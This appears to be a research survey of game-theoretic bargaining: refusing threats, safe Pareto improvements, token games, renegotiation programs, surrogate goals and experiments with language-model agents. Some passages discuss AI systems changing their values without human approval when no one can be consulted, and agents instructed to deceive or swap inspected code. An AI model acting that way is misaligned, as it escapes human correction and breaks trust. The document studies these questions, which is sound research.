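The two countries with the clearest policies of refusal top the list. This doesn't show that refusing fails to deter, because the table doesn't adjust for how many citizens of each country were in dangerous places, and Jenkins notes that Americans and Britons are found almost everywhere. The numbers are also small, averaging about eight American cases a year, and nobody can count the kidnappings that the policy prevented.

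His explanations for weak deterrence match the conditions in the theoretical argument. Kidnappers may not know the policy, may not believe it, or may not care about it. They had reason to doubt it in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get American hostages out of Lebanon. Some hostages went free, but kidnappers took others. Some kidnappers don't care about the policy because they want something they can get even if the government refuses their demands, such as publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill. Others expect to collect from a family or an employer, since the American policy has never stopped private parties from paying.

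Refusal can also redirect threats to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line on kidnappings in the 1970s, its policy may have worked as the theory predicts, but guerrillas turned to company executives as victims who would pay. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals deter it. A ransom shows kidnappers that the method works and funds their next operation. Refusing removes only one of their motives, and perhaps only one of several possible payers. In his view, what happens to the kidnappers matters most. Kidnapping declined where the authorities caught and punished them or destroyed their organizations. Such enforcement makes threats riskier to carry out even when the victim gives in, so its effect doesn't depend on the victim's resolve.

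Much of the harm from refusing concessions falls on the hostages. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from West Point, the American military academy, which found that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western ones. Taken at face value, this difference would outweigh even the largest reduction in kidnappings estimated by Brandt and colleagues. On that estimate, concessions lead to 187 kidnappings for every 100 under refusal, so refusal would save hostages' lives only if it less than doubled each hostage's risk of death. The comparison is crude, because hostility to the United States probably explains part of the difference in murder rates, as Jenkins notes, and because ransoms also fund attacks on other people. But it shows that a policy can reduce the number of threats and still leave the victims as a group worse off.

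### Contracts that can't punish

If refusing threats has such serious drawbacks, it may be better to make threats unenforceable. In the model by Celik and Peters, players can make commitments that depend on each other's, but the commitments bind them only if everyone agrees. If the contracts disagree in any way, all are void, and each player then acts in its own interest. A firm therefore can't commit in advance to cut its price to zero to punish another firm for staying out of a cartel.

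In the Harm game, this removes the threat. If player 2 refuses to sign, player 1 is free to choose again and prefers Rest to Harm. Both players then Rest and get 2, so neither has to accept less. The agreements that remain on the frontier are exactly those of the Work–Rest game. The players lose nothing useful, because Rest was enough to support cooperation. Player 2 doesn't have to build a reputation for refusing, and no one has to classify player 1's proposal as a threat or an offer.

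The remedy doesn't protect people outside the agreement. The two shops in the earlier example could still sign a contract to charge 5, which would leave their customers no better off than price matching does. It also stops only punishments that a player wouldn't want to carry out. In Chicken, Dare is the best reply to an opponent who Swerves, so a player who expects the other to Swerve can still hold out for 5 without a contract. Celik and Peters mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the players would have only one equilibrium if the contracts failed. The remedy also requires someone to make sure that the players have no other way to bind themselves, such as a program that carries out the threat regardless of how a court rules.

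When players have private information, their offers can make refusal less attractive even without punishments. Celik and Peters compare this to a couple discussing marriage. If the talks fail, the two are as free as before, but each has learned something from the position the other took, and this may change their relationship.

The same thing can happen between two firms choosing how much to produce, as in Celik and Peters's example. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 48 or 56, firm 2 has a unit cost of 52 or 80, and neither knows the other's cost. The price is 80 minus their combined output. Suppose each cost is equally likely and firm 1's is 48. If the firms fail to agree and have learned nothing about each other, firm 1 expects a profit of 196. If firm 2's offer reveals its cost, firm 1 earns about 128 when that cost is 52 and 256 when it is 80, an average of about 192. Firm 1 would therefore accept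 slightly worse terms than if firm 2 had revealed nothing, even though firm 2 has made no threat and will simply act in its own interest if the talks fail.

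## Improving every outcome without agreeing on one

The proposals so far are meant to determine who gets what, or to keep threats from determining it. Players who can't do either may still agree that some outcomes are needlessly bad for everyone. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory tell their representatives to hold a lottery for it instead. Each country has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war, but nobody has to fight.

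Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out a theory of such changes in 2022 and called them safe Pareto improvements. They change how the players play a game and leave every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. The coin toss in Chicken is not a safe Pareto improvement, because a player who would have won 5 gets only 3 on average.

### Comparing games without predicting them

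To know that a change is safe, the players have to know how the outcome of the new game relates to the outcome of the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, imagine someone who chooses which game Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. If the options are Chicken and a payment of $5 to each, the choice depends on how Alice and Bob would play Chicken. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that the general problem of predicting which equilibrium people will play is probably unsolvable. They rely instead on two assumptions about pairs of games:

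- An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the player more whatever the others do. Dropping such an action doesn't change how people play the rest of the game.
- People play two games alike if the games have the same structure and contain no strictly dominated actions. "The same structure" means that each player's payoffs in one game are its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

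Neither assumption predicts what anyone does in a single game. Game theorists have long used the first. The second is natural for players who look only at payoffs, since multiplying and shifting the payoffs just changes the units. It is less certain for players who rely on focal points, because a round number or a familiar label might stand out in one version of the game but not the other.

In the 2022 theory, players send delegates to play for them, with instructions to use only some of the available actions and to treat the outcomes as if they had different payoffs. The delegates then play as they would have played the original game, but reach outcomes that are better for the players. This works only if the game already contains a suitable set of better outcomes.

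### A milder game of Chicken

The token games that Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) require less than that. In a token game, each player privately writes a word on a piece of paper, then both reveal their words. The words matter only because the players have committed beforehand to what they will do after each pair of words.

In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a third action for player 2, Concede, to the game of Chicken discussed earlier.

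| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves | Player 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always gets less from Concede than from Swerve, so it never Concedes. By the first assumption, the players treat the game as ordinary Chicken. But Concede leads to the highest total, 8, and players who can commit to side payments can share it. They agree to play this token game:

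| Words written (player 1, player 2) | Chicken | Token game | What the players have committed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both Dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both Swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

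Each payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as Chicken. By the second assumption, each player writes the name of the move they would have made in Chicken. No payoff in Chicken is above 5, so the change lowers none of them.

The players can accept this game even if each expects to win. Suppose each plans to Dare and thinks the other will Swerve with probability 0.9. Each then expects 3.6 from Chicken, which is more than the coin toss offers, but 4.3 from the token game. Both are wrong about the other, but when they both write "Dare", each gets −2 instead of the −9 they would have got in Chicken. The token game also helps players who would have played the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, in which each Dares one time in six. It raises their average payoff from 2.67 to 3.83.

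Two players who both write "Dare" still collide 5 times in 12. Suppose they agreed to avoid these collisions by taking (4, 4) in that case too. Writing "Dare" would then be better whatever the other player wrote, so both would write it and get 4. A player who would have won 5 in Chicken would be worse off. To ensure that neither possible winner lost out, a fixed deal would have to give each player 5, but they have only 8 to share.

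### When a safe improvement exists

A token game can't change the payoffs of an efficient outcome, because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. If a player gets different payoffs at two efficient outcomes, neither payoff can change, and a rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged. Ordinary Chicken has no safe improvement of this kind, because (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are all efficient.

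Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider three further kinds of commitment that can help. The first is to destroy some of one's own payoff. With two players, a safe improvement that keeps the game's structure then exists when dropping the dominated actions leaves either no efficient outcome or a single efficient payoff pair. In the second case, the pair must also be the best remaining result for at least one player, and that player must have some other possible payoff.

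In one example, an outcome worth (4, 0) becomes (5, 0) because the players choose an outcome worth (5, 5) and player 2 burns (destroys) its 5. Player 2 would prefer to keep the 5, but then its payoffs would no longer have the structure of the original game, and nobody could be sure that the players would make the same choices. Burning therefore has limited value. If a two-player game has no safe improvement without burning, burning can help only one of the players.

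Side payments are more useful because the players then need to consider only their total payoff. If no outcome that remains after dropping dominated actions has the highest possible total, the players can switch to one that does and share the increase so that all of them gain. If some remaining outcomes have the highest total, an improvement can exist only if some player gets the same payoff in all of those highest-total outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest in the remaining game, and the player has at least one other possible payoff.

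Ordinary Chicken fails this condition because three outcomes share the highest total of 6, and each player gets a different payoff in each. But if player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for Daring while player 2 Swerves, only that outcome has the highest total. Player 1's other payoffs can then rise from −9 to −6, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 3.6, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. For example, if player 1 writes "Swerve" and player 2 writes "Dare", player 1 Dares, player 2 Swerves, and player 1 transfers 4 to player 2. The result is (2, 5) instead of (1, 5).

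Players can also sell a security to an outsider before the game. In ordinary Chicken, they can commit to both playing Swerve whatever they write, and then make payments that leave each with the payoff Chicken would normally give for what they wrote. If both write "Dare", each must end up with −9, so each pays 12 to the holder of the security. If the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium, in which both write "Dare" one time in 36, the security is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The players keep the sale proceeds, so their average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the highest possible.

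With a willing buyer, this works in almost every game in which some outcomes have a lower total than others, but only if the sale doesn't affect how the players play. The players must not commit to anything else before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a collision look likely. The buyer must have no influence over them, and they must not learn the price until afterwards, since they could infer from it what the buyer expects. The buyer takes an ordinary gamble and needs to estimate probabilities, even though the players don't. If no buyer is willing, two separate pairs of players can swap securities.

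### How often random games can be improved

To find out how often their methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They didn't include outside buyers. They measured the average gain in total payoff by treating all remaining outcomes of the original game as equally likely.

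| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| One fixed outcome, with side payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Delegates with changed payoffs | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Delegates with changed payoffs, with side payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with side payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

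Token games with side payments do best by far, but in 33 per cent of all games they help only one player. They let both players gain in about 13 per cent of games, compared with 8 per cent for token games without payments. A player who gains nothing has no reason to oppose the improvement or work for it.

The results improve if players also avoid actions that do worse than a random mix of other actions. Improvements then become 11 to 54 per cent more common, depending on the method, and token games with side payments work in 51.6 per cent of games.

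These percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence of how often real disputes could be improved. Payoffs in real disputes aren't random, and the people involved often know of bad options, like Concede, that nobody would normally choose but that these methods can use. In the random games, such options become rarer as the number of actions grows.

### Choosing among improvements

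Chicken with Concede has many safe improvements. The players could also add 1 to every payoff, or add 2 to all of player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged.

| Words written (player 1, player 2) | Chicken | Both get 0.5v + 2.5 | Both get v + 1 | Only player 1 gains, v + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −8, −8 | −7, −9 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 6, 2 | 7, 1 |
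| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |

Player 1 would like the last column best if it were sure of winning, and player 2 would like that column's mirror image. The players' beliefs about Chicken matter again. A player who is certain to win 5 gains nothing from the first improvement and 1 from the second. A player who thinks a collision is likely much prefers the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer noticed this difficulty in 2022 and called it the selection problem.

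The stakes are lower than in the original dispute, because players who fail to agree on an improvement play the game they would have played anyway. But each player can still hold out for the improvement it prefers, so they may end up with none.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their random games to measure how much the players would disagree. For games where both players could gain but wanted different improvements, they calculated what share of its greatest possible gain a player would keep in two cases.

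| Method | If the other player gets its favourite | Under the Nash bargaining rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates with changed payoffs | 46% | 82% |
| Delegates with changed payoffs, with side payments | 7% | 54% |
| Token game | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with side payments | 9% | 62% |

Side payments make the choice harder because the players can use them to move the gains from one to the other. They also increase the share of all games in which players disagreed about which token game to use, from 3.2 per cent to 8.4 per cent. The calculations assume that the players know what each improvement is worth to the other. Real players would have to ask each other, and they would have the same reasons to exaggerate in their answers as they do when talking about Chicken itself.

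### Renegotiating after a clash

Players can get part of the benefit without first agreeing on an improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé return to the two people whose AI assistants can't agree on a meeting slot. Slots 1, 2 and 3 are worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and not meeting is worth nothing to either person. Each person's program picks only its owner's favourite slot.

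Each person can instead use that program as the default inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up the outcome that its owner would accept in place of that result. If the other program would accept the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they both follow their defaults.

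If both owners list slot 3 as the replacement for a clash, they meet in slot 3 and get 1 each. But if one lists slot 3 and the other lists an equal lottery between slots 1 and 2, they still don't meet, so the selection problem remains.

Each program can fix this by listing a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, the programs use a rule fixed in advance to pick an outcome from the overlap, and the rule never picks one if another outcome in the overlap is better for both players. Player 1 can list slot 1 along with every outcome, including lotteries, that gives player 1 no more than 3 and player 2 no more than 1. If player 2 does the same for slot 2, the best outcome in the overlap is slot 3. If player 2 also accepts slot 1, player 1 still gets 3.

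The outcomes a player lists must also depend on those the other player lists. Suppose the sets would otherwise overlap only at (2.4, 0.8), a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of slot 1 and a 20 per cent chance of no meeting. If player 1 always adds slot 3 to its set, the rule might pick (1, 1), since neither outcome is better for both players. Player 1 would then lose 1.4 by being more flexible. It can avoid this by adding slot 3 only when the alternative is no meeting.

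Players need not also argue over the rule for picking an outcome, because they can get the same results under any rule by changing what they list. None of the rules therefore favours one side. Players still have to use the same rule, but this is like agreeing on a programming language.

### Why players will renegotiate this far

In the scheduling game, both players can count on getting at least 1. The payoff pair (1, 1) is the Pareto meet minimum, a term from Rabin's work on talk before a game. It gives each player the lowest payoff that player receives at any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes here are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them.

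A player risks little by agreeing to renegotiate to this point. Player 2 would get 1 if it gave way completely and accepted slot 1. If player 1 also lets player 2 have 1 after a clash, player 2 does no better by clashing than by giving way, so the offer gives it no reason to become more stubborn. If player 1 instead offered 1.5 after a clash, player 2 would do better by refusing slot 1, and player 1 could lose the 3 it might otherwise have got. Yudkowsky's policy for unfair deals similarly ensures that the other side gains nothing by insisting on them.

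Player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These run from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2 adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 3), and the sets meet at (1, 1). If the players were going to renegotiate to an outcome that gave one of them less than 1, they would extend their sets from that outcome in the same way.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that no player expects to lose by extending its program like this, even if the players have mistaken beliefs about each other. If a player is indifferent, they assume it chooses the larger set. They also need two assumptions about what each player believes:

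- A program that doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default. In other words, nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate.
- If a player adds only the outcomes just described, the other player doesn't respond by withdrawing any outcome it would have accepted. At most, it accepts some of the added ones.

The rule for picking an outcome must also leave neither player worse off if the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as its original pick.

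The guarantee's value depends on the game. In Chicken, the Pareto meet minimum is also (1, 1), so a collision is much less harmful to the players than the usual (−9, −9). In the Work–Rest game, the minimum is only (0, 0), which is below the players' security levels, so the guarantee adds nothing.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that players who have reached (1, 1) may never reach the frontier, even if they renegotiate for many rounds and both gain in every round. Suppose each player in the scheduling game believes that the other will almost certainly end up offering it 2.9, as long as it concedes 0.1 itself. Each then concedes 0.1 in tiny steps and waits for the other's offer. They finish at (1.1, 1.1), with a total of 2.2 out of a possible 4. Both are mistaken about the other, but the assumptions allow such mistakes. The same construction works for any concession, however small, so no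 payoff above 1 is guaranteed.

### When safer clashes lead to higher demands

A safe improvement is better for both players if they would have made the same choices without it. But a player who knows that a clash will do less harm may demand more, just as people with insurance may take less care. In Chicken, for example, if the players replace every collision with the Pareto meet minimum, each may be less willing to swerve.

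| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | 1, 1 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Dare is now never worse than Swerve, and it is better if the other player Swerves. If both players therefore Dare, they get 1 each, less than the 2.67 they would have got in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, even though the change improved the only outcome it affected. The theorem about renegotiation doesn't exclude this, because it only compares programs with the same default. The players might not have chosen that default if they couldn't renegotiate. The token game with 0.5v + 2.5 avoids the problem by halving all the differences between payoffs, so Daring is no more attractive than before.

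DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé did their work on renegotiation at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London. In its research agenda, the Center suggests that players will agree to a safe improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and considers two ways to define this condition.

Under participation independence, a player demands the same whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. A player who meets this condition and Dares against opponents who will renegotiate must also Dare against those who won't, and risks −9 if they Dare too. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and requires a player to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. A player who demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it hadn't expected its opponent to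 renegotiate, meets the first condition and violates the second. The Center hasn't settled which condition players need, and the stricter one is harder to check because it concerns what a player would have done with different beliefs.

Oesterheld has pointed out a related gap in the theory. The two assumptions about how people play imply that the token game is better for both players than Chicken, but not that it is better than everything else a player could do, such as committing to Dare before anyone proposes a token game. A player who thinks it can win the commitment race may therefore have no interest in a safe improvement.

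### Giving threats a harmless target

In the model of stubborn bargainers described earlier, player 1 sometimes has to carry out its threat to Harm. Surrogate goals would make this less damaging. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose player 2 in the Harm game sends a delegate to bargain and gives it an extra goal, which is to stop player 1 from flying a red flag. The delegate minds the flag exactly as much as it minds Harm, but player 2 doesn't care about the flag at all. Flying it costs player 1 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would lose by choosing Harm over Rest. Player 1 therefore prefers to threaten the flag. If the delegate gives in to either threat 90 per cent of the time, the payoffs are:

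| Player 1 threatens | The delegate gives in | The delegate refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6, 0 | 1, −2 | 5.5, −0.2 |
| The flag | 6, 0 | 1.1, 2 | 5.51, 0.2 |

Both players gain when the delegate refuses, and nothing changes when it gives in. The delegate doesn't have to care about flags, as long as it gives in to the new threat exactly as often as it would to the old one. If player 1 doubts this, player 2 can choose a surrogate that is easier to threaten, which compensates player 1 for the risk.

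Player 2 will be tempted to break this rule, because a flag does it no damage and it could safely tell the delegate to refuse more often. If player 1 suspects this, it will go back to threatening Harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other decisions about bargaining. The agent will then care about the flag when it decides what to concede, so it will have no reason to refuse more often.

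Surrogate goals can also encourage threats by reducing the threatener's loss from carrying them out. If both players would otherwise Rest, player 1 gains by threatening Harm only if player 2 gives in more than 20 per cent of the time. With the flag, the threshold is 18.4 per cent. So if player 2 gives in 19 per cent of the time, the flag leads player 1 to make a threat it otherwise wouldn't, and player 2's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.62. The range in which this happens is small because player 1 loses only slightly less with the flag than with Harm. It grows if player 2 has to reduce that loss further to make the surrogate credible. The definition of a safe improvement doesn't cover player 2's loss if it holds player 1's decision to threaten fixed.

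Surrogate goals don't protect player 2 from extortion, because a delegate that gives in to the flag still leaves player 2 with 0. Renegotiation has the same limit, since someone who accepts the other person's favourite meeting slot gets 1 whether or not the programs could have renegotiated after a clash. The Center regards this as an advantage, because changes that don't affect bargaining power neither make demands clash more often nor make either side easier to exploit. Both sides can therefore accept them without agreeing on what is fair. But a player who wants better terms has to get them another way, such as by refusing threats, and the other side may then be less willing to adopt a safe improvement.

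### What could prevent AI systems from using them

The Center on Long-Term Risk published its agenda in April 2026 because it worries about conflicts between powerful AI systems that can make credible commitments. It expects such systems to use safe improvements by default, but thinks the systems or their developers could rule these improvements out by mistake.

AI systems could commit too early. In a commitment race, two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before learning that the other has done the same, and a successor with rigid orders can't renegotiate. Each system could instead commit to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But it might expect others to exploit this by demanding more, and so choose the rigid commitment anyway.

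A sensible safety rule, such as forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, could have the same effect. If a war between AI systems had killed the people who could approve a change, the system would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. This exception is risky because the system would have to judge for itself whether a change of values counts as a surrogate goal.

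Even systems that are free to use a safe improvement may not want to. The results on renegotiation assume that players commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that simultaneous timing isn't essential, but says this needs checking. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation could also fail, since an agent might know only that its opponent uses some kind of safe improvement, and demand more from all such opponents.

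The agenda also reports a flaw in the published program for renegotiating with sets. The program offers the Pareto meet minimum to any opponent that renegotiates, however aggressively. In the scheduling game, an opponent that might have settled for an equal lottery between slots 1 and 2 can therefore hold out for slot 2, knowing it will get slot 3 if this fails. Making the offer depend on the opponent's behaviour seems to fix the flaw, but the Center hasn't yet formally confirmed that it does.

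The Center plans to test whether current AI models make mistakes that would rule out safe improvements. Some tests will check whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, or fails to suggest a safe improvement where one would clearly help. Others will check whether a model can recognise a safe improvement from a definition, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, and tell settled questions from disputed ones. The Center wants to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that instruct other agents. It will also test whether models do better when given relevant reading material. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for these tests and what would count as a clear failure.

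The Center has only informal evidence so far that current models reason poorly about safe improvements, even when given a lot of background. It expects clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how much the results will reveal about later systems. It is also wary of training models to avoid these failures, because a model that learns to delay commitments in general might delay the ones that make safe improvements possible.

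## Where the views part, and what experiments show

Many of the disagreements between these approaches are factual ones about whether players predict each other well enough to reach an equilibrium, how much they know about each other when they commit, and whether people give in to someone who has committed to hurting them. Experiments with people, learning agents and language models bear on all three questions, although few were designed to answer them.

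### Whether players predict each other correctly

In an equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to what the other actually does, so players who choose separately have to guess each other's choices correctly. The results of Nash, Abreu and Pearce, and Pei are about players in equilibrium. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let players be wrong about each other, and Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid predicting equilibria.

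The two views make different predictions about Chicken. In two of the game's three equilibria, one player Dares and the other Swerves. In the third, both Dare, and so collide, one time in 36. If many pairs of strangers each played once and clearly more than 3 per cent of the pairs collided, their expectations couldn't have matched, provided that the payoffs covered everything they cared about. If every player expected the other to Swerve, every pair would collide. Naming outcomes is a less useful test, because in one equilibrium of the naming game the players name different outcomes about two-thirds of the time.

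Learning agents have passed an easier test. In the experiments in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, every agent proposes an action for itself at each step of a game, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them. If all the agents commit, they carry out the proposals; otherwise, each acts freely. The agents learn by trial and error, and each tries to increase only its own reward. But when an agent adjusts its proposals, it considers how the change would affect the others' willingness to commit.

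| Game | Payoffs | What the agents learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: −1 each. Both defect: −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3 | Both cooperate |
| Grid game | At every step, a player gains 1 for each square it has advanced and loses 2 for each square the other has advanced | Both stay at home |
| Taking game | If only one player takes, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Otherwise both get 0 | Take turns |

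In the taking game, no deal within a single round benefits both players, so the researchers let the agents commit to several rounds at once. Taking turns for 16 rounds gives each player 8, whereas without commitments both always take and get nothing.

The researchers compared these agents with three alternatives. Agents that learned independently always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, as did agents that could promise each other part of their rewards. A mediator that recommended actions to maximise the agents' total reward did second best when it had no constraints, but it failed to settle on anything when it also had to respect each agent's interests. None of the alternatives learned to cooperate in the grid game.

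These results show that self-interested agents can learn to expect cooperation from each other, but the conditions were favourable. The agents trained together, so they had thousands of chances to correct their guesses, and the games are symmetric, so there was an obvious fair outcome. Even then, the researchers worried that agents might get stuck in mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium, so they tested a version that penalises proposals leaving anyone worse off than having no deal. With this penalty, groups of up to ten agents accepted each other's proposals more than 99 per cent of the time in a public-good game. Stastny and colleagues' agents, which trained separately and held different norms, mostly failed to cooperate.

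Players who use programs can guess less if they can read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly for about 88 per cent of the programs when the researchers hid the programs' telltale names, and for about 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that act at random were harder to predict.

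If two players each misread about one program in eight and their errors are independent, both read correctly only 77 per cent of the time. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the test question was simpler than choosing a good commitment, which would require a player to know how the other program responds to many different programs, including ones that threaten it.

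Abreu and Pearce's theory builds on an earlier model of stubborn bargainers by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on the earlier model and added stubborn players whose demands the researchers had chosen. Ordinary participants imitated these players, broadly as the model predicts. The researchers also found signs of "complementary" players, who made demands that fit around the stubborn players' demands instead of copying them.

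This is good evidence that people understand the value of a reputation for stubbornness. It is weaker evidence that their expectations would match elsewhere, because the researchers decided what stubborn players demanded. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) shows that if stubborn players instead choose their own opening demands, rational players can get any feasible payoff in equilibrium, as long as stubborn players are rare. Like Wolitzky's result, this means that people can use the theory to decide what to demand only if they already share an expectation about what stubborn opponents demand.

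An experiment could settle much of this by having strangers, or language models from different developers, make a single binding choice in Chicken after privately predicting what the other will do. If the predictions are accurate and collisions stay below one in 36, theories of equilibrium will have passed a demanding test. If most players collide after predicting that the other will Swerve, the case is stronger for methods that work without accurate predictions, such as safe Pareto improvements.

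### What players know when they commit

Players who reason in the same way will act very differently depending on when they learn of each other's commitments. If both commit without knowing the other's commitment, Ellingsen and Miettinen's model predicts that both will often demand everything. If one player commits first and the other learns of it in time, the other concedes, as in Schelling's example of the house. If commitments bind only after everyone has seen and accepted them, no one is bound to an incompatible demand, and the players can reach an efficient outcome by a procedure like Xiong's.

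Most experiments with artificial agents use commitments that require everyone's consent. The agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* see all the proposals before they commit, so committing first gives no advantage. They also can't threaten to punish a refusal, because if someone declines, each agent chooses its next action without regard to what anyone proposed. The experiments therefore show what agents can achieve once a designer has removed both the commitment race and the threats, but not whether agents would choose such a system for themselves.

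Commitments through code may also be less reliable than the theory assumes. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that the owner may be able to change it after the inspection. Suppose player 1 in the Work–Rest game shows player 2 a program that Works if player 2's program does the same, and then replaces it with one that always Rests. If player 2 has already committed because of the first program, player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 and player 2 gets nothing. A player who suspects this will treat the program as a nonbinding promise.

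Partial information may still be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports prisoner's dilemma simulations in which programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other.

#### Programs that their owners can rewrite

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied what happens when players can revise their commitments. Two agents, both running the language model Kimi-K2, each wrote a program that could read the other's code. The programs played ten rounds of a game. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. The agents did this ten times in each of ten independent runs.

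One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players moved around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gained 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and lost 2 whenever the other player took one of that colour. The researchers told one group of agents to maximise their payoff, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to use deception where it helped.

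The programs used each other's code most in the first of the ten stages, and much less after that. The agents still reacted to each other, but mostly by rewriting their programs between stages, so the programs had less need to read code. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, and many ended up as versions of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

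This makes the experiment a better guide to revocable commitments than to permanent ones. An agent could correct a bad commitment after at most ten rounds. The agents could also sustain cooperation by punishing each other later, as in any repeated game. To isolate the effect of conditional commitments, researchers would need to have each agent write one program and play once.

#### Promises that agents can break

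In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared binding agreements with ones that agents can break. In their game, two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip. Otherwise the player gets nothing.

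Players can trade chips directly. Alternatively, they can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but a player may break that promise when the time comes. In the contract versions, they have up to eight turns of conversation to agree on terms before anyone moves. The researchers tried three types of contract:

- a list, in a form a computer can execute, of the squares each player will pay for on the other's behalf;
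- the negotiation itself in ordinary language, which another language model reads at every turn to decide whether it covers a move;
- a promise to transfer up to 20 points to the other player on reaching the goal.

On some boards, neither player can finish alone, so both need a deal. Boards where only the red player can finish alone are harder, because an apparently fair deal gives the red player no reason to agree. Suppose the blue player needs a single red chip. Without a deal, the red player gets 70 points and the blue player gets 0. If they swap one chip for one chip, both get 70, so the blue player gets the entire gain. If they shared the gain equally, as they would under Nash's rule when players can transfer payoffs, the blue player would give eight chips for one, and the red player would get 105 points and the blue player 35.

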